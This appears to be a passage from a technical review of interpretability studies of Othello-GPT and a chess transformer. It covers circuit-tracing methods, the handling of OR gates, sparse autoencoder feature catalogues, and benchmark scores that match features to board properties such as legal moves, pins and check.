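In the last row, removing *a* changes the output, but the method still gives *a* no credit, so the problem isn't limited to redundancy between two inputs. A feature can raise *Y* by activating a neuron that increases *Y* or by silencing one that decreases it. He and colleagues explain that their formula captures the first kind of influence but gives zero for the second once the neuron is completely silent.

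The two main contributors to feature 319 in the dictionary for layer 4's MLP (L4M319) were both constants, namely the offsets of the dictionaries for layer 4's attention output and layer 3's MLP output. Constants do not explain why the feature is active in some positions and not in others. The researchers conjecture that a neuron is implementing an OR, but do not confirm it. They report that for most MLP features the offsets contribute little and the decomposition is interpretable, though they give no count.

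### Patching and OR gates

He and colleagues add that patching cannot in theory identify both inputs of an OR either. This is true when inputs are ablated one at a time, and it has caused problems in practice. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built a one-layer toy transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR, and ran three automated methods on it. Two of the methods found only one of the heads, and the third found neither.

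Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish *noising*, which puts corrupted activations into a normal run to see what breaks the behaviour, from *denoising*, which puts normal activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. If an OR gate's inputs *a* and *b* both start at 0, restoring either one switches the gate on, so denoising finds both. Denoising does badly on AND gates, where restoring one input has no effect while the others are still missing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes the incomplete recovery of OR gates to most current methods relying on noising.

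For Othello-GPT, denoising would mean starting from a position in which C5 is illegal and patching in the features for one line at a time. This would separate the effects of the lines, but it would require the altered inputs that the Fudan group wanted to avoid.

### Why legality may be the hard case

A move is legal if it flips tiles along at least one line. Because this is a logical OR, Approximate Direct Contribution may be weakest where the network combines several lines into "C5 is legal". This is an inference from the toy circuits that He and colleagues do not test.

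Much depends on how the network builds the OR. If each line detector simply adds to the score for C5, the output is *a* + *b* and both lines get full credit. But the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so a square that is legal along two lines should not end up with a higher score than a square that is legal along one. Something has to cap the sum, either in the legality features or later. One way to do it is

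$$a + b - \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

When both lines qualify, each gains 1 from the plain sum and loses 1 through the open gate, so its credit is again zero and the constant gets all the credit. When only one line qualifies, the gate is closed and that line gets its full credit of 1. This circuit gives the same outputs as the OR above, but the method handles it better.

Tracing a legality feature should therefore be most reliable when only one line makes the move legal. In the worked position, both the column and the row make C5 legal, so a trace might show little contribution from either. A large contribution from constants would be a warning sign, as it was for L4M319.

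### The check against direct patching

He et al. compared Approximate Direct Contribution with direct patching on 180 features, the three most active in each of the six MLP layers for each of 10 random game sequences. For every feature, they listed the five most important earlier features according to each method, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.68. Two lists that share four of their five entries score 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically disagreed about roughly one contributor in five.

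This is reasonable evidence that holding the gates constant identifies most of the same main causes as removing a feature and letting the gates respond. The true agreement may be higher than measured, because the network has many features with nearly the same meaning, and the score drops when the two methods pick different near-duplicates.

However, the check cannot detect a cause that both methods miss. Direct patching is a form of ablation, so for an OR with two active inputs, the two lists could agree perfectly and both be wrong. The check also samples only the strongest features and ignores the size and order of the contributions.

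Each comparison with direct patching covers a single layer, but a trace from a legality feature back to the moves passes through several, so errors could accumulate along the way. The group did not run the comparison for attention, reasoning that those decompositions are linear and should in theory match direct patching exactly. This is true only when the attention pattern is held fixed, so the decompositions don't explain how the softmax produces that pattern.

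Each trace also applies to only one input. He et al. do not claim a universal understanding of Othello-GPT. They used the method on selected positions, for example to trace a feature for a newly flipped disc back to three moves along one line.

### Later methods from the same group

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to hold MLP gates constant by replacing each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model, with a transcoder. An active transcoder feature is a weighted sum of earlier features, with the same weights for every input, so every earlier feature that contributes to it gets credit. The method also automates the search by discarding unimportant features during a single backward pass through the network. It still holds the attention shares fixed, and its results still apply to one input at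 a time. A version of the OR problem could also remain, because the graph contains only active features and would miss an influence that works by turning a feature off.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer's few heads with thousands of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Lorsa is meant for features that several of the original heads compute together. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with transcoders for a language model and lists the feature pairs that explain why a Lorsa feature attends to a given position. This partly fills the gap in explaining attention.

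The group still uses interventions in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which applies transcoders and Lorsa to the chess network Leela Chess Zero. To find connections, they subtract a feature's contribution from the residual stream and run the rest of the network again. This measures actual effects, including those that pass through the softmax, but, like patching, it gives the network unfamiliar inputs and misses redundant causes.

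## The 2024 Fudan study: legality features late, flip features early

He and colleagues applied their tracing method to a network with 1.2 million parameters, which they had trained on about a billion Othello sequences. Its top prediction is legal 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li and colleagues' larger model, but the group judged it good enough for studying the same internal structure. They trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because dropout encourages the network to store the same information several times.

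### What each layer writes

In this study's square names, the letter gives the row, counted from the bottom of the board, and the number gives the column. Feature names give the layer (starting from 0), then A for attention or M for MLP, then the feature's number in the dictionary.

| Part of the network | What many of its features describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (L0A, L0M) | The move just played, sometimes with the direction of a flip | L0A53: g-3 was just played. L0M996: a-4 was just played and flipped the disc above. L0M195: c-1 flipped the disc to its right. L0M205: c-1 flipped the disc diagonally up and to the right |
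| Middle layers (L1A to L4M) | Who has a disc on a square | L1A626: f-1 holds an opponent's disc. L1M158: e-2 holds one of the player's own discs |
| Last attention layer (L5A) | Empty squares | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| Last MLP layer (L5M) | Legal moves | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

The stages overlap, since features for the current move also appear in the second, third and fourth MLP layers. Still, this is the order one would expect from Lin and colleagues' work on the larger network.

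He and colleagues report that the dictionaries contain every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes, although the group didn't specify which features the dictionaries should learn. They don't say how many of the 60 playable squares have a legality feature, or how many possible flips have a flip feature.

Each named flip feature is tied to one square and one direction. A move on c-1 can flip discs in five directions, and the catalogue names features for two of them. The label for L0M996 covers flips of b-4 only when the move is on a-4, though moves on many other squares can also flip b-4. It still covers several line patterns, because a move on a-4 can flip from one to six discs up the column and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

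Feature L5M733 appears to be active whenever b-3 is legal, and it directly raises the network's score for b-3. Its label has no direction in it. If the label is right, this is a compact legality feature.

The difference seems a little odd, because a move flips discs along the same lines that make it legal. It may come from how the network uses the information. After a move, the network has to track direction because it determines which discs change colour. When the network scores b-3 as a possible next move, it doesn't matter which line qualifies.

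The group's dictionary setup also favours compact legality features. This close to the output, detectors for b-3 all contribute to the same score, so they can show up as one feature. The dictionary is also small, with only about 256 live features. That is enough for 60 compact features, but too few for one feature per square and direction (304), let alone one per line pattern (960).

Narrower detectors could still exist among the layer's 512 neurons, because the dictionary receives only the sum of their outputs. L5M733 is therefore evidence that the network represents legality compactly in this layer's output, but it gives little evidence of how the network computes legality.

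### How the network registers a flip

The group's main examples come from the eighth move of one randomly chosen game. White has just played b-4, flipping the black disc on c-3. These are the squares that matter (blank cells play no part in the example and may or may not hold discs):

| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | | | Black |
| **d** | White | Black | White |
| **c** | Black | White, just flipped | |
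| **b** | | | White, just played |

The flip runs along the diagonal d-2, c-3, b-4. White played d-2 on move 6, Black answered with c-3 on move 7, and White trapped that disc on move 8.

He et al. call the white discs, including the newly flipped ones, "mine" at this point because White has just moved. Lin et al. take the viewpoint of the player who moves next, so they would call the same discs "theirs".

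The paper is inconsistent about which disc flipped. The main text and one caption give c-3, but the caption for the flip circuit has White playing b-3 and flipping c-2 with the help of d-1, which is the same diagonal moved one column to the left. The rest of the example shows that c-3 is correct, because the group describes c-2 as still black after move 8. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, combines the two versions and lists d-2, c-2 and b-4 as the squares involved, which can't be right either because they don't lie on a straight line.

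(The column numbers have a similar problem. He and colleagues say that columns run from 1 to 8, but their board diagram runs from 0 to 7 and one of their features refers to e-0. If the catalogue counts from 0 throughout, the b-3 of L5M733 is in the fourth column.)

The trace starts from L1M379, a feature in the second MLP layer that indicates that c-3 and d-4 are both "mine". Using Approximate Direct Contribution, the group looked for the earlier features that contributed most to it. The top three all come from the first attention layer, and each retrieves one of the three moves on the diagonal. He and colleagues read the circuit as follows:

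1. The first attention layer gathers the moves d-2, c-3 and b-4 at the current position.
2. Its heads add information about whose disc each one is.
3. The second MLP layer checks for the sequence white, black, white, and concludes that c-3 is now white.

The first step follows directly from the trace, but the evidence for the second is weaker. When the group split the contributions by attention head, heads 6 and 7 both contributed to one of the three features (L0A629), while only head 7 contributed to the other two. L0A629 is an example of *attention superposition*, in which several heads jointly produce one feature. But head 7 contributes to all three features, and the three discs were not all played by the same side, so the choice of head can't be the network's only way of distinguishing the two sides' discs.

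The move number could supply the missing information, since Black and White normally alternate. The group found something similar for the head that attends to the opponent's moves. Both the features for who had just moved and the vectors that encode the two moves' places in the list contributed to one of the head's high attention scores.

The third step, the AND, is a reasonable interpretation that the group didn't test separately. In their trace of one board, three features each increase L1M379's activation. A circuit that only added up evidence, and needed just two of the three features, could produce the same trace. Telling the two apart would require removing the features one at a time, or finding boards where exactly two of the conditions hold, and checking whether L1M379 stays inactive. An AND is plausible because the rules of the game require all three discs.

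The first attention layer can pass on who *placed* a disc, but not who owns it now, because it reads only the moves and their order, and nothing has computed the board yet. In this example, both discs still belonged to the players who placed them. Black had placed c-3 one move earlier, and the d-2 disc was still white.

A disc's original and current owners often differ. The disc on D4 in the earlier worked position changed colour three times without ever appearing in the move list. A circuit that used only each disc's original owner would get many such lines wrong, so the network must either handle them with other circuits or correct the mistakes later. The L1M379 circuit would then resemble neuron L1N421, which is also in the second MLP layer and approximates the answer well from incomplete information. This remains an inference from the architecture, because He and colleagues don't test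 their circuit on lines where a disc has changed hands.

Whether L1M379 should count as a flip feature is also debatable. Anthropic describes it as generally corresponding to c-3 being "mine", which can be true many moves after a flip, or without one. On that reading, the circuit shows how a flip updates a board feature. The catalogue's directional flip features are in the first MLP layer, early enough to contribute, but none is among the top three contributors. Perhaps the dictionary has no feature for a move on b-4 that flips up and to the left, or perhaps its contribution was smaller. Either way, the study doesn't show what the network uses its directional flip features for.

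### Combining the flip with older board information

The second circuit continues from there. He and colleagues took the most active feature in the third attention layer on the same input, L2A474, and traced it back in the same way. L2A474 represents six squares at once, namely every disc in the diagram except the new one on b-4. Its three leading contributors come from three different move positions:

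| Position | Feature | What it contributes | Main attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6 | L1M179 | d-2 is white | Head 5 |
| Move 7 | L1M755 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are black | Head 2 |
| Move 8 | L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are white | Head 5 |

The group suspects from the heads' attention patterns that head 5 attends to moves by the player who has just moved, and head 2 to moves by the opponent. This split would solve a problem with relative colours. Black had just moved at move 7, so the network stored the three black discs as "mine", but by move 8 it has to store them as "theirs". If head 2 reads only from the opponent's moves, it can swap the labels every time, while head 5 can copy them unchanged.

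For each of the three contributions, the main head accounts for over 100% of the total (110%, 105% and 113%) because the remaining heads contribute slightly in the opposite direction. Ge and colleagues found a more extreme case in GPT-2, where an opening-bracket feature supplied 314.2% of the activation of an "inside square brackets" feature at a point where a closing bracket was suppressing that activation.

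The head percentages mean that each piece of information travels almost entirely through one head, but the three pieces together don't fully explain L2A474. He and colleagues say that the top three contributors account for only a small proportion of its activation, though they don't give the figure. They say that most of the other contributors mean the same or nearly the same thing, because the network's features are redundant even without dropout. If so, the three-part circuit is a fair summary of many parallel connections. But the paper has no tally of those other contributors, so a reader can't check how much of the activation the summary covers.

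Even with that gap, the circuit shows how the network can track the game without needing a finished board from the previous move. In this example, the third layer at move 8 combines what the second layer computed at moves 6 and 7 with the latest flip. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes a similar mechanism, in which heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, so the network only has to add the new disc and the flips.

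Copied information may be out of date. At move 7, c-3 was black. If head 2 copies that along with the other black discs, something at move 8 has to outweigh it, and L1M379 is a good candidate. He and colleagues suggest that the network may retrieve outdated boards all the time and usually compensate with later board states or flip features. When the compensation fails, the outdated board could lead to an illegal prediction. They call the search for such failures "Transformer Pathology" and leave it for future work. This network makes one illegal prediction in every 200, so it would have provided many cases to study.

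### How far to trust the labels

He and colleagues named each feature in the catalogue by looking at the boards on which it is most active. They first tried displaying 64 boards per feature, but found patterns hard to see and the method prone to illusions. They then built an interface that summarises the top 2,048 boards out of 1.2 million, including which square was just played, which squares are legal, the average colour of each disc and how often each disc flipped. For example, f-1 is the last move on all 2,048 boards for feature L0A622, so its label is "current move = f-1".

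Using only the top 2,048 boards is sensible for generating labels, but it leaves out most of a feature's behaviour. Anthropic reads the paper as saying that the dictionaries average about 60 to 100 active features at a time. With roughly 256 live features in each dictionary, a typical live feature would be active on a quarter to two fifths of all boards, and the top 2,048 are less than 1% of those. In Anthropic's experience, dictionaries this dense tend to have features that mean several things at their lower activations, so it asks for a check of how specific and how sensitive the features are.

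Nobody measured precision, recall or F1. This matters a lot for L5M733, because all of its top boards could have b-3 as a legal move even if the feature responds mainly to one line. For example, it might be strongly active when b-3 is legal along its row, but weakly active or silent when b-3 is legal along a diagonal. The plot of average disc colours might reveal this by showing a clear line of discs, but He and colleagues don't discuss that plot for L5M733. A useful measurement would be recall across every line that reaches b-3, which should be high if the feature is compact.

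In the higher MLP layers, the descriptions are sometimes hardly sparse, with the number of active features approaching 128, the dimension of the vector. Any 128 independent directions can reproduce any 128-dimensional vector exactly if the weights can be positive or negative, whether or not the directions mean anything. Near-perfect reconstruction is therefore little evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own units.

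He and colleagues attribute the density largely to Othello itself, and admit that their training was probably not optimal either. The first explanation makes sense for the middle layers, since a board with 30 discs contains a lot of facts, and the group observed that features become active more often as the game goes on. It works less well for the last MLP layer if that layer marks legal moves, because usually only a small share of the 60 squares are legal at once. Dozens of the active features would then have to be duplicates, activate weakly on boards where their label is false, or represent something other than legality. The catalogue doesn't help to decide between these possibilities.

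The two board circuits also come from a single position, chosen at random but early in the game. Anthropic estimates that a transformer with *L* layers can perform only about 2*L* sequential steps, which makes 12 for this network. A position after eight moves is still below that limit, and its discs have had little opportunity to change colour repeatedly. The problem gets harder later in the game, but the study contains no circuit from that stage. He and colleagues acknowledge that they present only a few representative cases with clean structures.

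### The legality circuit that nobody traced

The flip circuit lends some support to the idea of many local rules. It comes from a different network than L1N421 and uses learned features instead of neurons, but in much the same way, it uses the move just played and a few particular squares along a line to compute something about more than one square. L1M379 covers two squares, L1M755 three and L2A474 six, so the network doesn't seem to represent the board with one separate feature per square in these early layers.

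One circuit is not enough to establish whether there are *many* such rules, or how they relate to each other. Lin and colleagues checked whether L1N421 has counterparts elsewhere on the board, but He and colleagues did not do this for the L1M379 circuit. The trace may not even apply to other boards on which c-3 flips, because connections through an ordinary MLP layer have no fixed strength, as Ge and colleagues point out.

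The study's largest gap is that He and colleagues never trace L5M733 backwards to the board, only forwards to the score for b-3. So the study doesn't show whether "b-3 is legal" depends on separate lines of discs, as the local-rules account predicts.

The catalogue hints that the last MLP layer might combine one check for an empty square with evidence from several lines. Every line pattern for b-3 requires b-3 to be empty, and the last attention layer writes "empty" features immediately before the last MLP layer writes "legal" ones. But the catalogue lists no feature for a qualifying line, such as a run of discs that a move on b-3 would flip. If the network has detectors for such lines, they may be neurons inside the last MLP layer, where the group chose not to place a dictionary.

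The study's own method could be used to look for separate line detectors. The Approximate Direct Contribution of an earlier feature is a sum over neurons, so it shows which neurons carry that contribution. One could trace L5M733 on boards where b-3 is legal only along the row, and on boards where it is legal only along a diagonal. If different neurons and different board features were responsible in the two cases, that would be good evidence for separate line detectors behind a compact feature. If the same neurons were responsible whichever line qualified, that would count against the local-rules account. Boards with several qualifying lines would be less informative, because the method can miss the inputs to an OR.

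## A benchmark that scores features against board properties in Othello and chess

He et al. labelled their features by looking at boards. A program can instead label every position and calculate how well each feature matches the labels. In early 2024, one researcher did this for an eight-layer Othello-GPT, using an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 6. The researcher looked for single features that indicate whether a given square is empty, "mine" or "theirs", and counted a feature as a match if its AUROC was above 0.9.

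The 64 squares have 192 such facts in total. Linear probes passed the threshold for 180 of them, all except the 12 about the central squares, whereas SAE features passed it for only 9. All nine were about empty squares, which are the easiest to detect because they depend only on whether a square appears in the move list. The count rose to 33 with a different SAE design and earlier layers.

This network made illegal predictions 5% of the time, but its training probably doesn't explain the poor result, because another team found nearly the same thing with SAEs trained on Li and colleagues' much more accurate network.

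A reader commented that, except for "this square is a legal move", there was no clear reason to expect features to match board facts as probes do. The reader added that the sparsity penalty could lead an SAE to learn "A and B" and "A and not B" as two features even if the network represents A by itself. Combinations of features might then classify the board well when no single feature does.

Several of the features that seemed to match legal moves turned out to detect empty squares. A legal square has to be empty, and an empty square is often legal, so a feature that detects one also scores fairly well as a detector of the other.

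### The networks, the dictionaries and the properties

Karvonen and colleagues presented a larger benchmark at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. It covers Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT and a chess network with the same architecture. The chess network learned from 16 million human games in Portable Game Notation (PGN, e.g. "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), which it reads one character at a time. Its predicted moves are legal 99.8% of the time.

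For each game, the group trained over 500 SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer. The SAEs have 4,096 or 8,192 features and vary in the strength of their sparsity penalty. The group recorded activations only when White was about to move, so "mine" always means white.

The board state properties fall into two classes:

- *Piece positions.* Othello has 128 of these, because each square can hold one of my discs or one of theirs. Chess has 768, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece.
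- *Strategy properties*, for chess only. A dozen describe the whole board, such as "the player to move is in check" or "there is a pin on the board". Another 64 record which squares the opponent threatens, and 64 more record which squares the player can legally move to.

### Coverage: the best single feature

Coverage measures how well individual features match individual properties. To turn a feature into a yes-or-no classifier, Karvonen and colleagues choose a cut-off *t* between 0 and 1 and count the feature as "on" if its activation exceeds that fraction of its maximum:

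$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

They then find the feature with the highest F1 score for each property *g* in the set *G*, and average these scores:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

A score of 1 means that every property has its own perfect feature. (The formula picks the best cut-off for each property separately, although the text describes a single cut-off for the whole set. The best value is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.)

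Nobody knows what score a good SAE should get. If the network represents arrangements of discs instead of single squares, an SAE that describes it faithfully will have low coverage of single squares.

### Board reconstruction: many features together

The second measure allows for features that are narrow but reliable. It uses one set of games to find every property that a feature predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. A feature that is active only when a white pawn is on e4 and a white knight is on f3 would count as a predictor of both facts, even though it is inactive in most positions where either is true.

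On a new set of games, each active feature then votes for all its properties. One vote is enough:

$$P_g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ for any feature } i \text{ with precision} \ge 0.95 \text{ for } g$$

The predictions for all properties together form a reconstructed board. The reconstruction score is this board's F1 score against the true board, averaged over the test positions with the best cut-off.

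$$\text{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_t F_1\big(P(x);\, \text{board}(x)\big)$$

The rule is effectively an OR over features, each of which may be an AND over squares. It has the same form as the rule for legal moves.

A feature that is active only once in the first set of games has a precision of 1 if that position happens to have the board property. Cao and colleagues, who reuse the benchmark in their work on detecting illegal moves, count a feature only if it meets the threshold on at least 10 positions. They also add a third class, "blank", to the two kinds of disc.

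### A detector that is never wrong and usually silent

Suppose a feature is active in 15% of the positions where C5 is legal, and never when C5 is illegal. It might detect one common line pattern. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.15, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.15}{1 + 0.15} \approx 0.26$$

If the dictionary has 20 such detectors and nothing better for C5, its coverage of "C5 is legal" is still 0.26, because coverage counts only the best feature. Reconstruction uses all 20. If they overlap at random, together they miss 0.85^20, or about 4%, of the legal cases, and the F1 score of the vote is 0.98. The score would be exactly 1 if the detectors together covered every line that can make C5 legal.

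Another dictionary's only relevant feature might mean "C5 is empty". If C5 is legal in 40% of the positions where it is empty, this feature has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4 for predicting that C5 is legal.

| What the dictionary contains for "C5 is legal" | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect compact feature | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 detectors, each never wrong and active in 15% of legal cases | 0.26 | 0.98 |
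| One feature for "C5 is empty" | 0.57 | 0.00 |

The empty-square feature isn't about legality, but its coverage score is far higher than those of detectors that are never wrong. It adds nothing to the reconstruction score because its precision is too low, but reconstruction scores are nearly the same for a compact feature and a collection of narrow ones. Both scores are therefore needed to tell whether a concept is compact. If both are high, a single feature matches the concept, and if reconstruction is high but coverage is low, the dictionary has split the concept across several features.

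The vote can be less precise than the detectors it combines. Real detectors only need a precision of 0.95, and if ten of them tend to be right about the same positions but wrong about different ones, their combined precision falls below 0.95.

### The Othello scores

These are the best results that Karvonen and colleagues got for piece positions with their SAEs. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the same activations and trained SAEs on versions of the networks with random weights.

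| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For Othello, the features together recover nearly the whole board, but the best single feature for a disc is mediocre on average, as the reader had predicted in the comment. This also explains how one SAE can match only 9 of 180 facts while another scores 0.95 on reconstruction. A match in the first project required a single feature to catch almost every case, whereas the reconstruction score only requires each active feature to be right.

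A coverage score of 0.52 is hard to interpret alone. A feature with no false positives would score 0.52 if it caught 35% of cases. The published figure is an average over 128 properties, so it could come from features that all do moderately well, or from near-perfect features for some squares and almost nothing for others. The earlier project found large differences across the board, with corner squares and the squares around the centre much easier than those in between.

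For example, when one narrow chess feature is active, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. When its activation is above half its maximum, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. The feature seems to represent an arrangement of pieces, and it gets more specific as its activation increases.

The Othello scores fit both the local-rules account and one in which features represent groups of discs that often occur together, whether or not they lie in a line, so they can't show which is right. A detector for "A1 empty, B1 theirs, C1 mine" would be highly precise for the discs on B1 and C1 but miss most of the positions in which either fact holds. A feature for a group of discs that often occur together would show the same pattern. Such features are plausible because big runs of one colour are common in Othello, and an SAE can use fewer active features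 by describing a run as a whole.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their dictionaries include features for "squares that are legal to play on", but their Othello scores cover only disc positions. They classed legal moves as strategy properties, and left out strategy properties for Othello because the network had learned from random play. The benchmark therefore omits legal moves, the one concept that Othello-GPT was trained to predict. It also has no properties for flipped discs.

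A follow-up comparison reconstructed valid Othello moves layer by layer. Reconstruction combines features, so it can't show whether any single one is a compact legality feature. Coverage of the 60 playable squares would be more useful, together with a check that the best features don't just detect empty squares.

The random network shows that an SAE doesn't find board features in just any set of vectors. Its Othello coverage is a respectable 0.27, but its reconstruction score is only 0.08, so hardly any of its features are reliable. A stricter comparison scores the trained network's MLP neurons directly, without an SAE. On Othello they do surprisingly well, though not as well as SAE features. So the neurons already represent some of the board properties that SAE features capture, as Lin and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also found when they studied neurons.

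### Does the type of SAE matter?

The group compared four types of SAE. The *standard* SAE uses the sparsity penalty described earlier, the sum of all activations. A *gated* SAE computes separately which features are active and how strongly. This counteracts *shrinkage*, a side effect of the standard penalty that makes activations weaker than the best reconstruction requires. The other two types are standard and gated SAEs trained with *p-annealing*, the group's own method.

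With p-annealing, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

where *p* starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 by the end of training. At *p* = 1, one feature with an activation of 4 costs as much as four features with an activation of 1. At *p* = 0.2, the single feature costs about 1.3 and the four still cost 4. The penalty thus comes closer to counting active features. Starting at 0.2 would make it easy for training to get stuck in a poor solution, so the group begins with the easier problem and adjusts λ along the way to keep the overall strength of the penalty steady.

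The paper plots the results for each type instead of listing them, but the plots are clear enough to rank the types. Standard SAEs with p-annealing have consistently better coverage than those without it, and do about as well as gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation to process each vector. For all four types, the best scores come from dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well with few active features.

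Dictionaries with 8,192 features have better coverage and reconstruction than those with 4,096, but the two sizes look equally good on *loss recovered*, the usual test of an SAE. Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts moves when the SAE's output replaces the original vector.

At these sizes, the extra room in a larger dictionary seems to raise coverage more than splitting concepts into narrower pieces lowers it. This is slightly surprising if one expects larger dictionaries to lower coverage. The result concerns piece positions, though, and legality might behave differently because so many line patterns can make a move to a given square legal.

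Later researchers have used the benchmark to test new designs. *Matryoshka* SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that broad features survive next to specific ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they do about as well as other types when up to 150 features are active at once and somewhat worse beyond that, although keeping broad features might be expected to raise coverage. The paper's explanation is that 150 is already a large share of the chess network's 512 dimensions. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses coverage and the 768 chess piece positions, but again not the legal moves.

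### Legal moves and threats in chess

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues did score legality. The following scores are for the best SAE on each measure, with the scores of SAEs on the random network in the last two columns:

| Property | Linear probe | Coverage | Reconstruction | Random: coverage | Random: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
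| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Piece positions | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
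| Castling is still allowed | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

(The row for piece positions comes from an appendix and is lower than the 0.48 and 0.85 in the paper's main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Single features match legal destinations much better than piece positions, with raw scores of 0.63 and 0.41, but most of this advantage disappears when the scores are compared with those of an untrained network. Legal destinations are common and follow regular patterns, so even an untrained network's features score 0.45. For both properties, the trained network's features cover about a third of the distance from the untrained network's score to a perfect 1.

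Voting hardly helps with legal destinations, since reconstruction is only 0.03 above coverage. If the dictionaries contained reliable detectors for most of the ways a square can become available, the vote should have recovered far more, as in the C5 example. Either many of those detectors are missing, or the features related to legal destinations are wrong too often to qualify. Threatened squares look more like the split-up case, with a reconstruction score of 0.93 and coverage of 0.71, but the random network also reaches 0.73 on reconstruction.

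Neither result carries over directly to Othello. In chess, several different pieces can have a legal move to the same square, and a move's legality also depends on the king's safety. The chess network is trained on human games, so representing legal moves that people would never play does little to improve its predictions, whereas a network trained on random Othello games predicts better if it finds every legal square.

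Some rows are even weaker evidence of board knowledge than their scores suggest. "Player can give check" has a coverage of 0.54, against 0.52 for the random network. A feature that is always on would score 0.52 for any property that holds in 35% of positions, so a coverage of 0.54 does not require a concept of checking. "Player still has a queen" has a coverage of 0.96, against 0.93 for the random network, probably because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on, so the move number helps predict whether the player still has one.

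The group had noticed this problem with piece positions. Early in the game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a network can predict much of the board just from how far the text has progressed. With starting squares included, an SAE on the first layer reached a reconstruction score of 0.52, although probes recover very little board information from that layer. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01, and the group excluded them throughout.

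The most convincing compact concept is en passant, a special capture available to a pawn immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside it. White can make this capture in 14 ways, depending on the columns of the two pawns, yet one feature has an F1 score of 0.90 for the concept as a whole, compared with 0.06 for the random network. The notation alone doesn't show whether the capture is available, because "d5" can mean a pawn advance of one square or two. The network must track where the pawn was before the move and whether White has a pawn beside it.

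A compact legality feature in Othello should produce this sort of result, with one feature responding to nearly all of the many disc patterns that make a move legal. But "C5 is legal" is about a single square, whereas "en passant is legal" applies anywhere on the board.

### Pins and rook threats

Two features appear to be more general, and the paper describes both as firing regardless of location. One fires when a rook threatens a queen, and the other when a player has blocked a diagonal check with a piece, which pins that piece to the king. The bag-of-heuristics account does not predict such general features for Othello, so the quality of the evidence matters.

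The pin detector and the rook-threat feature both have a precision above 0.95. But the coverage of "pin", which is the highest F1 score any feature reaches on that property, is only 0.33. With such high precision, the pin detector can therefore detect at most about a fifth of all pins. It covers many squares but only one of the situations that produce a pin. The benchmark has no property for rook threats, so the rook-threat feature has no coverage score. The nearest property, "player can capture the queen", includes captures by every kind of piece and has a coverage of 0.48.

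Forks and pins are also the properties on which linear probes do badly, scoring 0.68 and 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may not represent these properties linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all. If it does not represent them linearly, a low SAE score on them is not evidence of a flaw in the dictionary.

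The pin detector may have a simpler explanation in the notation. In a common opening, White plays "Bb5+" and Black replies "Bd7". The first move shows that a bishop has given check, and bishops always attack diagonally. The reply has no K, so the king did not move, and no x, so nothing was captured. The only other way to stop the check is to block it, and a piece that blocks a check from a bishop is always pinned. A feature could follow this pattern in the text without representing any squares, and it would fire regardless of where the pin was on the board. The group did not test for this.

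### The plus sign

"Player is in check" is the only property with perfect scores. Kutasov and Steinberg tested 30 features that the benchmark had identified as perfect classifiers for check (*Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*).

Chess notation marks every check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+", even though the position already determines whether the king is in check.

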